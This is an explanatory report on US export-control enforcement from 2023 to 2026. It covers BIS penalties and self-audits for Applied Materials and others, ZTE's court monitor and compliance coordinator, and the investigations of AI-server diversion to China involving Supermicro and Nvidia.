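In February 2026, Applied Materials, a Californian maker of chip-making machines, agreed to pay about $252.5 million for sending equipment to a Chinese chipmaker without a licence. BIS (2026) called this its second-highest penalty ever, after Seagate's. Unlike Seagate, Applied Materials will do all of its audits itself.

### The route through South Korea

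The customer was SMIC, a Chinese company that makes chips for other firms. It had bought 180 machines from Applied Materials for about $1.4 billion between 2016 and 2020. The case concerns ion implanters, which fire charged atoms into silicon to change how it conducts electricity. Applied Materials built the main parts in Gloucester, Massachusetts, and usually shipped them straight to customers.

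According to BIS's *Order Relating to Applied Materials Inc. and Applied Materials Korea* (2026), Applied Materials started planning another route in spring 2020 because it expected new restrictions on military customers might cover SMIC. Workers in Gloucester would partly build the equipment for an SMIC order, then ship it with the remaining parts to a subsidiary in South Korea. The subsidiary would finish the equipment, test it and send it to China.

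On September 25, 2020, BIS told Applied Materials by letter that it now needed a licence to send SMIC certain items, including this equipment. The next day a managing director told staff to "go into hyper drive" on the Korean plan. BIS added SMIC to the Entity List that December, which extended the licence requirement to everything subject to the EAR.

Applied Materials applied for licences to ship directly from Gloucester but did not wait for the answers. It stood to lose up to $150 million a year in implanter sales, and more than $1 billion a year if SMIC took all its business elsewhere. Between March 2021 and June 2022, it shipped the equipment for 54 implanters from South Korea to SMIC. BIS also charged it with two failed attempts, which brought the total to 56 violations involving about $126 million of equipment.

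### A test from customs law

The company's trade compliance group thought the work in South Korea made the equipment foreign. It relied on "substantial transformation", a test from customs law for deciding which country a product comes from, and gave a lot of weight to the hours of labour in South Korea. The company's software blocked shipments to SMIC, but staff overrode the block whenever a shipment passed a checklist based on this test.

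The test is not in the EAR, which cover US-origin items wherever they are. BIS decided that the equipment was still of US origin because production had begun in Massachusetts and nearly all the parts came from there. The EAR exempt many foreign-made goods in which controlled US content makes up no more than 25% of the value. Applied Materials could not use this exemption because it applies only to foreign-made goods.

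The company had some excuse for its mistake. As a lawyer quoted by Kharon pointed out, the EAR do not define "origin", and Applied Materials borrowed a test from a related area of law. But it was an experienced exporter that had applied to BIS for more than 1,100 licences, and nothing in the order suggests that it asked BIS whether the Korean route was legal before using it.

Accounts of the case differ on whether the company acted in good faith. According to Arnold & Porter's *BIS Announces $252.5 Million Settlement with Applied Materials over Alleged Unauthorized Reexports* (2026), BIS cited evidence of "active evasion". However, BIS did not charge the company with evasion or any violation that requires knowledge, and the order repeatedly calls the company's reading of the rules a misunderstanding. Applied Materials (2026) also called it a misunderstanding in its announcement. The Justice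 Department and the securities regulator closed their investigations without taking action.

BIS still seems to have taken a severe view. The fine is exactly twice the value of the equipment, which is the legal maximum. Under BIS's penalty guidance, the starting figure can be that high only if the case is egregious and the company did not voluntarily disclose it.

### The terms of the order

Applied Materials had 30 days to pay. It must also complete two internal audits, one for 2026 and one for 2027, and report the results to BIS's Boston office by July 1, 2027 and July 1, 2028.

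Tom's Hardware wrongly reported that the settlement requires "multiple external audits", while Manufacturing Dive correctly described them as internal. BIS announced that the company would make "annual certifications" in connection with the audits, but the order and the settlement agreement require only one certification, on staff training, due within 12 months.

The audits must cover the company's exports, re-exports and transfers of chip-making equipment to or within China, and the related record-keeping. Cadence's audits are broader, covering all destinations and products.

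The audits also cover only equipment that is "subject to" the EAR. This could be a serious weakness, because the company's mistake was to treat SMIC's equipment as outside the EAR. If the auditors start from the company's own list of controlled exports, they will miss any new mistake of the same kind. They would need to check whether equipment that the company considers foreign-made really is. BIS told the company to follow the agency's sample audit module, as it had told Seagate and Cadence, but did not specifically ask for this check.

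An outside auditor would probably have been more useful at Applied Materials than at Cadence. Cadence's sales team had kept information from the compliance staff, whereas at Applied Materials senior executives knew about the Korean route and supported it, and the compliance group made the legal mistake. Colleagues who audit such a decision may well share the assumptions behind it, and an outside export lawyer would be more likely to question them. BIS may have thought this risk was small because, as it announced, the compliance employees and senior executives responsible for the shipments no longer work at the company.

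The other compliance terms mostly preserve what the company already had. It must "continue" to train staff around the world, keep its procedures for alerting managers to suspected violations, and maintain an anonymous hotline for employees. The hotline has to be available worldwide but only in English, which may make it less useful to staff in South Korea and China.

BIS also imposed a three-year denial of export privileges and suspended it. The fine was due within a month, so for the rest of the three years the threat of denial mainly serves to make sure the audits arrive on time. If one is late, BIS can activate the denial for a full three years. Mondaq calls that "effectively the death penalty" for a company that depends so heavily on exports. As with Seagate, a report delivered on time would not trigger the denial, even if it disclosed many violations.

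### Coastal's suspended fine

Two months later, BIS settled with a much smaller supplier to SMIC. Coastal PVA Technology, another California company, makes brushes for cleaning silicon wafers. KPMG's *U.S. BIS reaches settlement with manufacturer for export control violations* (2026) counts 18 violations between May 2021 and May 2024, involving about $400,000 of goods. Coastal sold to two listed SMIC companies, mainly through distributors.

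The brushes were EAR99 items, the least restricted kind. BIS alleged that Coastal knew who the buyers were but did not know it needed a licence, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, a trade law firm. BIS blamed this ignorance on the company's lack of formal export compliance procedures.

BIS set a penalty of $1.7 million but suspended it for a year because Coastal had shown that it could not easily pay. If Coastal has met the settlement's conditions by then, BIS will waive the penalty. Arnold & Porter's *BIS Settles With Semiconductor Equipment Manufacturer That Exported EAR99 Technology* (2026) explains that Coastal's export staff must complete training within six months, and that the company must audit its compliance programme and send BIS the results within nine months, by mid-January 2027. Coastal must also disclose any violations the audit finds. By contrast, Applied Materials and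 Cadence must hand over the documents behind a possible violation but only "may" make a voluntary disclosure.

Coastal will probably conduct an audit instead of paying a fine. This arrangement seems reasonable for a small company that did not know the rule, but the audit may not be a strong check. A company that recently had no formal procedures is unlikely to have experienced auditors, and the people who review the sales could be the ones who handled them. The training should help a little, since it is due before the audit.

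Coastal could also hire an outside firm. Arnold & Porter, for example, offers to help companies with internal audits. But Coastal would decide whether to hire a firm and what to ask it to check.

### Audit terms since 2023

The table compares Coastal's terms with those of the three larger companies.

| Company | Settlement | BIS penalty | Audits | Who audits | Suspended denial order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
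| Seagate | April 2023 | $300 million | 3 | An outsider once, the company twice | Five years |
| Cadence | July 2025 | $95.3 million | 2 | The company | None |
| Applied Materials | February 2026 | $252.5 million | 2 | The company | Three years |
| Coastal | April 2026 | $1.7 million, suspended | 1 | The company | None reported |

This list is probably incomplete, especially for 2023 to 2025. It also leaves out a case that the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg summarises without naming the company or the year. That company knowingly exported goods to Iran and tried to conceal it. It had to pay $685,051 and complete three annual audits, under a three-year suspended denial order, but the firm doesn't say who would do the audits.

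In the three settlements after Seagate's, BIS required five audits and let the companies conduct all of them internally. This is decent evidence that internal audits have become normal, but three cases are too few to show that BIS has stopped requiring outside auditors.

BIS has not explained the change. It may no longer see a need for auditors to review past sales. Seagate's outside auditor reviewed mostly past sales, and the orders for Cadence and Applied Materials contain no such review. The change of administration in 2025 may also have mattered, though it did not make BIS more lenient about penalties, since Applied Materials paid the legal maximum.

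The size of the penalty does not predict who does the audit. Applied Materials' fine was almost 150 times Coastal's, but both companies audit themselves.

A large penalty doesn't always come with an audit either. In June 2026, Bosch, the German engineering group, settled for about $36.2 million, and BIS's *Order Relating to Robert Bosch GmbH* (2026) requires no audit. It also contains no suspended denial order, although BIS may deny Bosch's export privileges for a year if the company fails to pay.

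This is surprising because Bosch's violations were a lot like Seagate's. Two Bosch subsidiaries sold Huawei about $72 million of sensors and software between 2020 and 2024 after the company misread the foreign direct product rule. A compliance employee in Germany had confused it with the 25% rule for US content, and the sensor subsidiary relied on that employee's email for four years.

At least five other companies warned Bosch or the subsidiary that the rule might apply, according to Crowell & Moring's *DOJ’s National Security Division Announces First Declination Under New Corporate Enforcement Policy* (2026). One of them mentioned Seagate's fine. For most of the period, Bosch's US export control team consisted mainly of two people, one part-time. If BIS required audits based purely on how badly a compliance programme had failed, Bosch would have been an obvious candidate.

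Bosch most likely escaped an audit requirement because it reported itself. It stopped the sales when it discovered the problem, disclosed them to both BIS and the Justice Department, and added 66 employees to its trade compliance staff. The Justice Department declined to prosecute, on condition that Bosch give up its profits from the sales. BIS set its penalty at half the value of the sales, the highest starting figure in its guidance for a disclosed case that is not egregious.

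The engineering company Exyte had also disclosed its violations. *BIS's 2026 Enforcement Agenda Takes Shape* (Edwards, 2026) mentions audits for Applied Materials but none for Exyte. Cadence did not disclose its violations in time, and BIS's order against Applied Materials does not credit the company with any disclosure.

Disclosure may not explain every case, however. In August 2026, BIS fined Container Manufacturing, an Ohio company, $1 million for sending machine parts to Russia. The company had kept selling after its bank refused to process payments. Global Sanctions' *BIS reaches settlement agreement with Container Manufacturing Ltd over unlawful exports* (2026) mentions neither a self-disclosure nor an audit, although it does note that the company cooperated and improved its screening and records. (BIS also settled that month with Plexon over exports of eight systems for recording brain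 activity, but MLex's *US BIS announces enforcement settlement with Plexon Inc* (2026) covers only the charges.)

Still, these cases suggest that a chip seller or cloud provider could do more to avoid an audit by reporting a violation early than by keeping the sums small. If BIS does mostly save audits for companies that failed to come forward, letting them audit themselves, as it has since 2025, is a problem because those are the companies it has the least reason to trust.

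## ZTE's court monitor and compliance coordinator

ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecommunications equipment, has faced far closer outside oversight than Seagate, Cadence or Applied Materials. From 2017 to 2022, a monitor appointed by a federal judge reviewed its export compliance. BIS nearly destroyed the company in 2018 by activating a suspended denial order against it. A settlement later that year added a "special compliance coordinator", chosen by BIS, for ten years.

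### The 2017 plea and settlement

In March 2017 ZTE pleaded guilty to conspiring to export US goods illegally, obstructing justice and making false statements to federal investigators. It had used front companies to get American parts into telecommunications networks in Iran. In the parallel civil case it admitted 380 violations, 96 of which concerned its efforts to obstruct the investigation.

A BIS order published in the Federal Register (2018) describes the cover-up. In early 2016 ZTE formed a team of employees to destroy or sanitise records of its recent Iranian business. Each member signed a secrecy agreement with a penalty of about $150,000. ZTE also hid the records from its own outside lawyers and forensic accountants, and the lawyers unknowingly passed its false statements to the government. Outside auditors are of limited use if the company decides what they see.

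ZTE paid $892 million to the Justice Department, BIS and the Treasury. BIS suspended a further $300 million penalty and a seven-year denial of export privileges.

BIS's *Order Relating to Zhongxing Telecommunications Equipment Corporation and ZTE Kangxun Telecommunications Ltd* also required six annual audits. The court's monitor would do the first three. For the rest, ZTE would propose three unaffiliated consultants, and BIS could reject any of them. If the auditor found evidence of an unreported violation and ZTE did not report it to BIS within 14 business days, the auditor had to. Six years later, BIS's order for Seagate left out both BIS's power to reject auditors and the auditor's duty to report violations to BIS.

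### How the judge chose the monitor

Under the Department of Justice's original plea agreement with ZTE, the company would have proposed three candidates for monitor and prosecutors would have accepted or rejected them. Judge Ed Kinkeade, who had to approve the plea, changed this and appointed James Stanton, a Dallas lawyer and former state judge.

*Judicial Scrutiny of Corporate Monitors* (Levine, Rohlik and Gramer, 2017) explains that Kinkeade borrowed a rule from civil lawsuits to make Stanton a "judicial adjunct". The court, rather than the Justice Department, would approve Stanton's work plans and settle his disputes with ZTE. Kinkeade gave no reason for the change.

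Stanton handled civil and personal injury cases and had no experience in trade controls, according to The Express Tribune's *US experts resign from monitoring China's ZTE Corp* (2017), a Reuters report that relied partly on unnamed sources. He had dedicated a book to Kinkeade, whom he called his mentor. The revised agreement no longer mentioned the qualifications a monitor needed. ZTE and the Justice Department reportedly felt they had to accept Stanton because ZTE's temporary licence to buy American goods was about to expire.

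Stanton hired two specialist consulting firms in June 2017, and both left in late August after clashing with him over his approach. One source told Reuters that Stanton had at first restricted the firms' access to ZTE's documents and officials. He then turned to Ernst & Young, which had been ZTE's own auditor since 2004.

Kinkeade later praised the monitor's team for "excellent work", though he had appointed the monitor himself. ZTE had no say in choosing Stanton, which is appropriate for an independent monitor but did not ensure that he knew export law.

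### The false statements about discipline

In November 2016 and July 2017, ZTE's lawyers wrote to the US government about how the company was disciplining staff involved in the violations. Together, the letters covered 39 employees. ZTE said it had reprimanded some and would cut their bonuses by 30% to 50%.

On February 2, 2018, BIS asked for a status report on all of them, including their pay. ZTE admitted in March that the letters were false. It had not issued the reprimands until about a month after BIS's request, and all but one of those employees had received their 2016 bonuses.

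Accounts differ on who caught this. BIS attributed the admission to its own inquiries, while Kinkeade later wrote that the monitor's team had caught the company. Both may be right, because the monitor's first report reached BIS in January 2018, only weeks before the request. But BIS's version is better documented. The court sealed the monitor's report, and Kinkeade wrongly wrote that the plea had required ZTE to fire its board and chief executive, when it had required the departure of only four employees.

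ZTE (2018) responded that it had spent more than $50 million on export compliance in 2017 and provided over 132,000 pages of documents under the monitoring arrangement. It asked BIS why ZTE would risk a ban that would "effectively destroy the Company" just to avoid sending some letters and trimming some bonuses. BIS answered that ZTE had taken irrational risks throughout the investigation. It doubted that fining ZTE another $300 million would reform a company that had already paid $892 million and was still making false statements. On April 15, 2018, BIS activated the denial order for the full seven years.

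BIS activated ZTE's denial order without accusing the company of a new illegal export. It could do so because the suspension depended on ZTE committing no further violation of the export regulations, which forbid false statements to BIS. Seagate's conditions are narrower, so a false statement like ZTE's would have activated its denial order only if it concerned a payment or an audit.

### Three months under the denial order

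American suppliers provided 25% to 30% of the components in ZTE's network equipment and phones, according to The Express Tribune. Within weeks of losing these suppliers, ZTE announced that it was shutting down, Fortune (2018) reported. TechRadar describes this as a suspension of operations and says ZTE warned that its survival was at risk.

During trade talks with the United States, the Chinese government then asked for the ban to be lifted, and President Trump agreed. According to IR Global's *Export Ban on Chinese Company to be Lifted in Light of Fine*, he cited the loss of "too many jobs in China" and the harm to ZTE's American suppliers. On May 13 he posted that the Commerce Department had been told to "get it done". Some members of Congress planned to undo the resulting deal, but The Washington Times (2018) reported that they reached an agreement with Trump in July to drop the plan.

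ZTE signed a new settlement on June 7, paid $1 billion and put $400 million in escrow. BIS's *Order Terminating Denial Order Issued on April 15, 2018* (2018) lifted the ban on July 13, three months after it took effect.

The ban gave BIS great leverage, and ZTE accepted terms that went well beyond those of 2017. But Trump's stated reasons for ending it were jobs and trade, not better compliance. Wilbur Ross, then the Commerce Secretary, said the government could still "shut them down again", and it did have the legal power to do so. But a large company facing a denial order now has reason to think it can appeal to the White House, and a major American chip seller or AI developer would probably get a more sympathetic hearing than ZTE.

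### The coordinator and the monitor compared

BIS's *Superseding Settlement Agreement* of June 2018 required ZTE to replace its entire board within 30 days and dismiss every leader ranked senior vice president or above. ZTE also had to publish the export classification of every item it handled subject to the EAR, which would help other companies check whether a shipment needed a licence. It had to accept US checks on how its customers in China used controlled goods, outside the usual arrangement between the US and Chinese governments.

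The most unusual term was the requirement for a coordinator. BIS was supposed to choose one within 30 days but took until late August, when it picked Roscoe Howard, a former US Attorney for the District of Columbia. The U.S. Department of Commerce (2018) highlighted his work on corporate compliance and his more than 100 trials as a federal prosecutor, but mentioned no background in export controls.

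In October 2018 Kinkeade found that ZTE had violated its probation by lying. He extended the monitor's term by two years and gave the monitor the same powers as the coordinator, according to Caixin Global's *U.S. Court Extends ZTE Compliance Monitor's Term to 2022* (2018). The monitor and the coordinator therefore oversaw ZTE at the same time for about three and a half years.

| | Court monitor | Compliance coordinator |
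|---|---|---|
| Chosen by | The judge | BIS |
| Term | March 2017 to March 2022 | Ten years, to June 2028 |
| Staff | A team of lawyers, former investigators and specialists | At least six people expected |
| Access | Records, sites and staff within his remit, with a process for handling privileged material and state secrets; widened in 2018 | All staff, records, systems and sites related to export compliance |
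| Reports to | The court and ZTE's board, with copies to government agencies | BIS and ZTE's chief executive and board, equally |
| How often | Three reports planned for the first three years | Quarterly for a year, then at least twice a year |
| Who settles disputes | The court | BIS |
| Cost to ZTE | Sometimes millions of dollars a month, according to Reuters' sources | Fees and staff, with no cap in the agreement |
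| Publication | Reports sealed | No requirement to publish |

The coordinator is better protected from ZTE than an ordinary outside auditor is from a client. Only BIS can remove the coordinator, and ZTE cannot hire the coordinator or any of the professional staff until five years after the order ends. The original plea set a wait of only two years for the monitor. ZTE also cannot claim legal privilege to keep the coordinator's own documents from the government.

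The coordinator must promptly notify both BIS and ZTE of credible evidence that ZTE failed to report a potentially illegal transaction. Under the original plea, the monitor would normally go to ZTE's general counsel first and tell prosecutors himself only if the company did not.

The agreement is less clear about what ZTE may withhold. ZTE promises not to claim legal privilege over compliance records the coordinator wants to see, but the same paragraph states that nothing in the agreement requires ZTE to waive that privilege. The coordinator's right of access has no exception for Chinese state secrets. When BIS requests documents, however, ZTE may withhold state secrets if it describes each document and confirms that it has asked the Chinese government for permission to release it. An overseer who works inside the company may therefore see records that BIS cannot easily get by request.

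### Five years of sealed reports

Levine and colleagues had expected the monitor's link to the court to make his reports more public, since Americans generally have a right to see documents that judges use. Instead, a 2017 agreement on the monitor provided for sealed reports and closed hearings, according to iTnews Asia's *Reuters, Dow Jones move to unseal ZTE case records*, and his bills were also sealed.

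In June 2022, Reuters and Dow Jones asked the court to open the records. ZTE and the prosecutors both indicated they would oppose this. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, which provided the news organisations' lawyers, argued that the secrecy kept the public from judging whether the monitor's appointment and the evaluation of ZTE had been fair. Protecting trade secrets is a weak reason to hide how much the court-appointed monitor charged.

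### How probation ended

ZTE's probation ended on March 22, 2022. Kinkeade found that ZTE had taken part in another felony, but he did not punish the company further. His ruling in *United States of America v. ZTE Corporation* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas, 2022) is the fullest public account of the monitor's work.

The felony concerned visas. In March 2021 a grand jury in Georgia had indicted the director of a ZTE laboratory in New Jersey. He allegedly got Georgia Tech, a university in Atlanta, to sponsor Chinese scientists for research visas, then put them to work in his own lab. ZTE's parent company in China had reviewed and approved the expenses. ZTE argued that it was not responsible for a subsidiary's actions, but it had promised in its plea that its subsidiaries would commit no felonies either. After a hearing, Kinkeade found the allegation true under a lower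 standard of proof than a criminal trial requires.

He summed up ZTE's compliance with the word "sometimes". He gave the company some credit for its new management and for building compliance programmes almost from nothing, but he called the programmes' effectiveness "questionable" and noted that the outgoing executives had chosen their own successors.

Kinkeade also doubted that he had any real punishment left. ZTE had already paid the maximum fine and served five years of probation, the usual limit, and it was unclear whether he could impose a new term. He could not send a company to prison. He complained that a company that had received the maximum sentence had little incentive to cooperate, and said he had seen signs of that attitude in ZTE during the final year.

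The monitor had raised three other concerns that were more relevant to exports than the visa scheme was. The monitor's concerns were that ZTE had not set up compliance programmes at every subsidiary and affiliate, had not corrected improper exports of controlled items, and relied on untested or flawed compliance software. In February 2022, prosecutors told the court that they were not in a position to prove these violations and the coordinator was well placed to review them. Kinkeade left the three matters to the Justice Department and the coordinator.

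This result is discouraging for anyone who hopes monitors will enforce the rules. The monitor had a large team, wide access and five years, and he reported what he considered serious export problems. But he could not penalise ZTE, and the prosecutors would not present his findings as violations.

### The coordinator since 2022

The coordinator's term lasts as long as ZTE's probation with BIS, which ends in June 2028. If the coordinator resigns or BIS removes them, ZTE must retain a replacement within 30 days. So unless BIS has changed the terms, ZTE should still have a coordinator in December 2026.

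The coordinator also took over ZTE's audits when the monitor left. The 2018 settlement had raised the number of audits from six to nine, and the coordinator is responsible for the last six. Each covers 12 months. The last report was originally due in May 2026, but the extension of the monitor's term probably pushed this back to May 2028.

BIS has kept its leverage better than the court did, because the penalty it can threaten doesn't shrink as the settlement nears its end. If ZTE breaks the terms at any point before June 2028, BIS can collect the $400 million in escrow and impose a new ten-year denial, starting from the date it found the breach.

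It is unclear how much BIS has used this power. BIS does not appear to have penalised ZTE over any of the monitor's three concerns. The coordinator may have found that ZTE had fixed them, or BIS may have decided that the concerns did not justify a step that could shut the company down again.

### Would prosecutors impose a monitor today?

Monitors used to be common in some corporate cases. In 2016 the Justice Department required one in more than half of its foreign bribery settlements, according to Levine and colleagues. The department's policy has moved back and forth since then. In September 2022 Deputy Attorney General Lisa Monaco told prosecutors not to presume for or against requiring a monitor.

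In May 2025 Matthew Galeotti, then head of the department's Criminal Division, issued a memo that discourages monitors in that division's cases unless the benefits outweigh the costs. Prosecutors must consider:

- the risk that the company will commit further crimes that harm US interests
- whether a regulator or another part of government already oversees it
- how good its compliance programme is when the case is settled
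- whether it can test and update that programme itself

The memo also caps monitors' hourly rates and requires an approved budget, so a monitor in one of these cases could not easily run up bills like those reported for ZTE.

Export cases usually go to a different part of the department, the National Security Division. Under the division's 2024 policy, a company that reported itself and had an effective compliance programme by the time of the settlement would generally not get a monitor. In 2026 the department adopted a common policy for nearly all corporate crime. This policy also favours companies that report themselves, and the division applied it when it declined to prosecute Bosch.

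A monitor is therefore unlikely in a new export case. Prosecutors let Cadence report on its own compliance even though it had pleaded guilty and had not come forward in time. A company would be most likely to get a monitor if it destroyed evidence and lied to investigators, as ZTE did.

BIS's existence may make a monitor even less likely, because prosecutors who follow reasoning like Galeotti's can point to BIS's audits as existing oversight. But BIS now tends to let companies do those audits themselves, so prosecutors and BIS could each rely on the other for a check that neither provides.

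BIS could still install a coordinator without the Justice Department, as it did at ZTE, but none of its settlements with Seagate, Cadence, Applied Materials, Coastal or Bosch included one. ZTE accepted a coordinator because it was cut off from its American suppliers and had to settle to survive. BIS had no such leverage over the other five companies.

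## The Supermicro and Nvidia investigations of 2026

In March 2026, federal prosecutors in New York charged three people linked to Supermicro, a California server maker, with conspiring to send servers containing Nvidia's AI chips to China. By December, committees in both houses of Congress were questioning Nvidia's chief executive about how its chips reach China. These cases involve the AI industry much more directly than the earlier ones. But prosecutors have not publicly charged either company, and neither appears to have settled with BIS.

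### When a sale of AI chips needs a licence

BIS controls advanced AI chips under entry 3A090 of its Commerce Control List, and computers and circuit boards that contain them under entry 4A090. It uses ".z" codes for products that contain a controlled chip but appear elsewhere on the list for another reason, such as encryption. BIS's *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026) confirms that the agency's latest guidance covers all these products. A server maker therefore has the same duties as a company that sells bare chips.

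A seller needs a licence to send these items to China. Since November 2023 it has also needed one to send them to a buyer elsewhere if the buyer or its ultimate parent is headquartered in China, Macau or another country in the group BIS calls D:5. For example, a seller needs a licence to send them to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore.

Exporters had some reason to doubt that this rule still applied. In January 2025, the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule merged it, for the most powerful chips, into a new worldwide licence requirement. That May, BIS announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, and some exporters asked whether the older requirement still applied. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), issued on May 31, confirmed that it did.

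The answer came a year late, and a company that sold chips to a Chinese-owned data centre in Malaysia in the meantime could have broken the rules by misreading them, as Seagate and Bosch did. Rosenbaum and Levitt (2026), in *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*, warn exporters not to treat the 2025 announcement as a "blanket safe harbor". The guidance also refers exporters to the rules on voluntary self-disclosure. Greenberg Traurig, in *‘Enforcement Pause’ Has Limits*, thinks this may mean BIS expects exporters to review past sales and report any problems.

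BIS said that "bona fide" data-centre operators may keep using and servicing the chips they already have until further notice. It did not define "bona fide", and the guidance does not excuse the companies that sold the chips.

A seller that does apply for a licence may not get one. Under a rule in the Federal Register (2026), BIS reviews applications to send certain less powerful chips to China case by case. It presumes it will refuse applications to supply Chinese companies elsewhere, so a Chinese company may have a better chance of getting these chips legally in China than in a country such as Singapore.

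### Warning signs about a customer

Unlicensed sales directly to a Chinese address are fairly easy to spot. Violations are harder to spot when a buyer elsewhere in Asia promises to use the servers itself and then passes them on. In those cases, the seller's liability depends largely on what it knew or chose to ignore.

In May 2025, BIS gave companies guidance on preventing diversion of AI chips. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*, the guidance includes new warning signs in customers' behavior and the structure of their deals, and recommends checks. Because BIS has published these warning signs, a seller will find it hard to claim it didn't know about them.

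A company's own compliance work can also become evidence against it. If the compliance team flags a customer and executives ship anyway, BIS can argue that the company was aware of the risk, though a company that skips these checks is no safer.

### The charges over Supermicro's servers

The defendants are Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, who co-founded Supermicro and sat on its board; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, an outside broker. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York summarised the indictment in *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*. Each man faces three conspiracy counts, the most serious of which carries up to 20 years in prison.

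Prosecutors allege that the men used a company in Southeast Asia as the apparent customer, with false documents naming it as the end user, while many of the servers went on to China. The company bought about $2.5 billion of servers in total between 2024 and 2025, which news reports often mistake for the amount smuggled. Prosecutors give a figure only for diversions over a few weeks in April and May 2025, when they allege that at least $510 million of servers went to China.

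The most important allegations here concern audits. As the intermediary's orders grew, Supermicro's compliance team put shipments on hold and began audits. According to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), the indictment accuses Liaw and Chang of getting the holds removed and undermining the audits. Chang allegedly helped control access during audits, arranged for a "friendly" auditor, and helped produce false leases to make the customer seem to have enough data-centre space.

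The defendants also allegedly had thousands of non-working replicas set up for Supermicro's auditors to inspect, including during an August 2025 audit. They later reused some of the replicas for a Commerce Department inspection, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York.

If the allegations are true, they are a serious warning about internal audits, because Supermicro's compliance team noticed something was wrong and tried to stop the shipments while one of the company's own directors worked against it.

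Sun is the only defendant known to have pleaded guilty. MLex's *Supermicro consultant pleads guilty in US to role in AI server diversion* reports that newly unsealed court documents revealed his plea in October 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China* reports that he pleaded guilty under an agreement with prosecutors and is due to be sentenced on September 8, 2027. It is not public whether he agreed to cooperate.

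Sun's plea makes it more likely that the scheme existed, but it is not an admission by anyone else. Liaw denies the charges, and Chang was still a fugitive when prosecutors announced them.

### Supermicro's position

On the day prosecutors unsealed the indictment, Supermicro's *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026) said that the company was not a defendant. Its chief executive, Charles Liang, later wrote that the accused men had deceived the company and broken its policies. Supermicro cut ties with all three, Liaw resigned from the board, and the company named an acting chief compliance officer. Prosecutors partly support Liang's account by describing the compliance team as a target of the deception.

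Supermicro's independent directors also began an investigation, with help from the law firm Munger, Tolles & Olson and the consultancy AlixPartners. Tom's Hardware's *Supermicro fires several employees following investigation* describes the results, which the company announced in August 2026. The investigators reviewed the transactions in the indictment and a selection of sales to other customers. They found no evidence that any current member of senior management had known of the alleged scheme. Supermicro dismissed several employees and agreed to adopt all the investigators' recommendations on export compliance.

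The finding does not clear everyone who ran the company at the time, because it covers only current personnel and Liaw was a senior vice president until the scandal.

Supermicro's investigation had outsiders review past sales, as did the audit that BIS required of Seagate. Unlike Seagate's audit, it covered the suspect transactions. But Supermicro's directors commissioned it, and no public order requires the company to give BIS the findings or the underlying records.

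BIS could still bring a civil case against Supermicro itself, since it doesn't have to prove that a violation was wilful. If BIS could show that the company illegally exported the $510 million of servers, the maximum fine would be about $1 billion, more than three times what Seagate paid. Supermicro would have a decent argument for leniency because its compliance staff had tried to intervene, but it is probably too late to get much credit for voluntarily reporting the violations, because prosecutors made them public first.

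### Megaspeed and Nvidia

Nvidia designs most of the chips in dispute, but they often reach the companies that use them through one or more other companies. Server makers such as Supermicro build the chips into computers and sell those computers to data centres and cloud providers.

One of those cloud providers was Megaspeed, a Singaporean company. The Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) took the unusual step of publishing a timeline of their investigation on November 16:

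- In 2024, the Commerce Department opened an investigation into possible export violations by Megaspeed.
- In May 2025, its investigators asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to the company.
- In June 2025, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. BIS agents and Singaporean officers inspected the company that month and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang.
- The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation of Megaspeed.

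Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed only after the government had asked for the records. The request may have been Nvidia's first good reason for concern, so the timing doesn't show that the company had missed something. But an auditor would want to know what Nvidia had checked before then and what it had found.

Megaspeed says its business is lawful. Singapore's police found insufficient evidence that Alice Huang had committed offences related to suspected false declarations about server purchases, but warned her for giving inaccurate information that played down her role in the company. Singapore is still investigating Megaspeed and six other people, according to The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026).

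The case became front-page news in November 2026 because of reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had an affair with Alice Huang. Some US officials suspect her of ties to Chinese intelligence, which Beijing denies. Jensen Huang resigned, and Nvidia's board reinstated him on November 23.

The affair matters to export compliance because it could have given Huang a personal reason to help a customer under investigation. Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, told House investigators that one "must consider the possibility" that Huang had wanted him to contact the government about Megaspeed as a favour to her, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From NVIDIA General Counsel Tim Teter’s Transcribed Interview* (2026). Teter was describing a suspicion, and no investigation has publicly confirmed it.

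### The board's new committee

Nvidia announced changes to its oversight when it reinstated Huang. The board had recently formed a National Security and Export Control Committee, made up only of independent directors, to oversee trade compliance. The committee is hiring lawyers with national security experience, who will bring in specialist advisers. Nvidia is also looking for its first chief compliance officer, who will report to a board committee. A separate group of independent directors is still investigating the suspected foreign intelligence effort to target Huang.

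These changes are sensible, especially the reporting line. At Applied Materials, senior executives supported the plan that led to the violations, and a compliance officer who reports to the board has a better chance of stopping such a plan.

It is less clear how firmly the board would oppose Huang. He returned only days after its chair told investors that the board did not intend to bring him back (Nolan, 2026, *Nvidia board votes unanimously to reinstate Jensen Huang*). President Trump took credit for the reversal. Unlike a company under a BIS order, Nvidia can change or dissolve the committee whenever it likes.

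### Licensed sales to China

Much of the criticism in Congress concerns sales that the government approved. On November 19, Brian Mast, the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, released normally confidential licence records. Companies had asked to sell 3.4 million Nvidia and AMD chips to China, and BIS had approved more than 879,000. The approved buyers included Alibaba and Tencent, which the Pentagon lists as Chinese military companies.

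The number of chips that reached China may be lower. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) reports that the records are marked "Approved, not shipped". The Pentagon added some of the buyers to its list only after BIS had approved their licences, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026).

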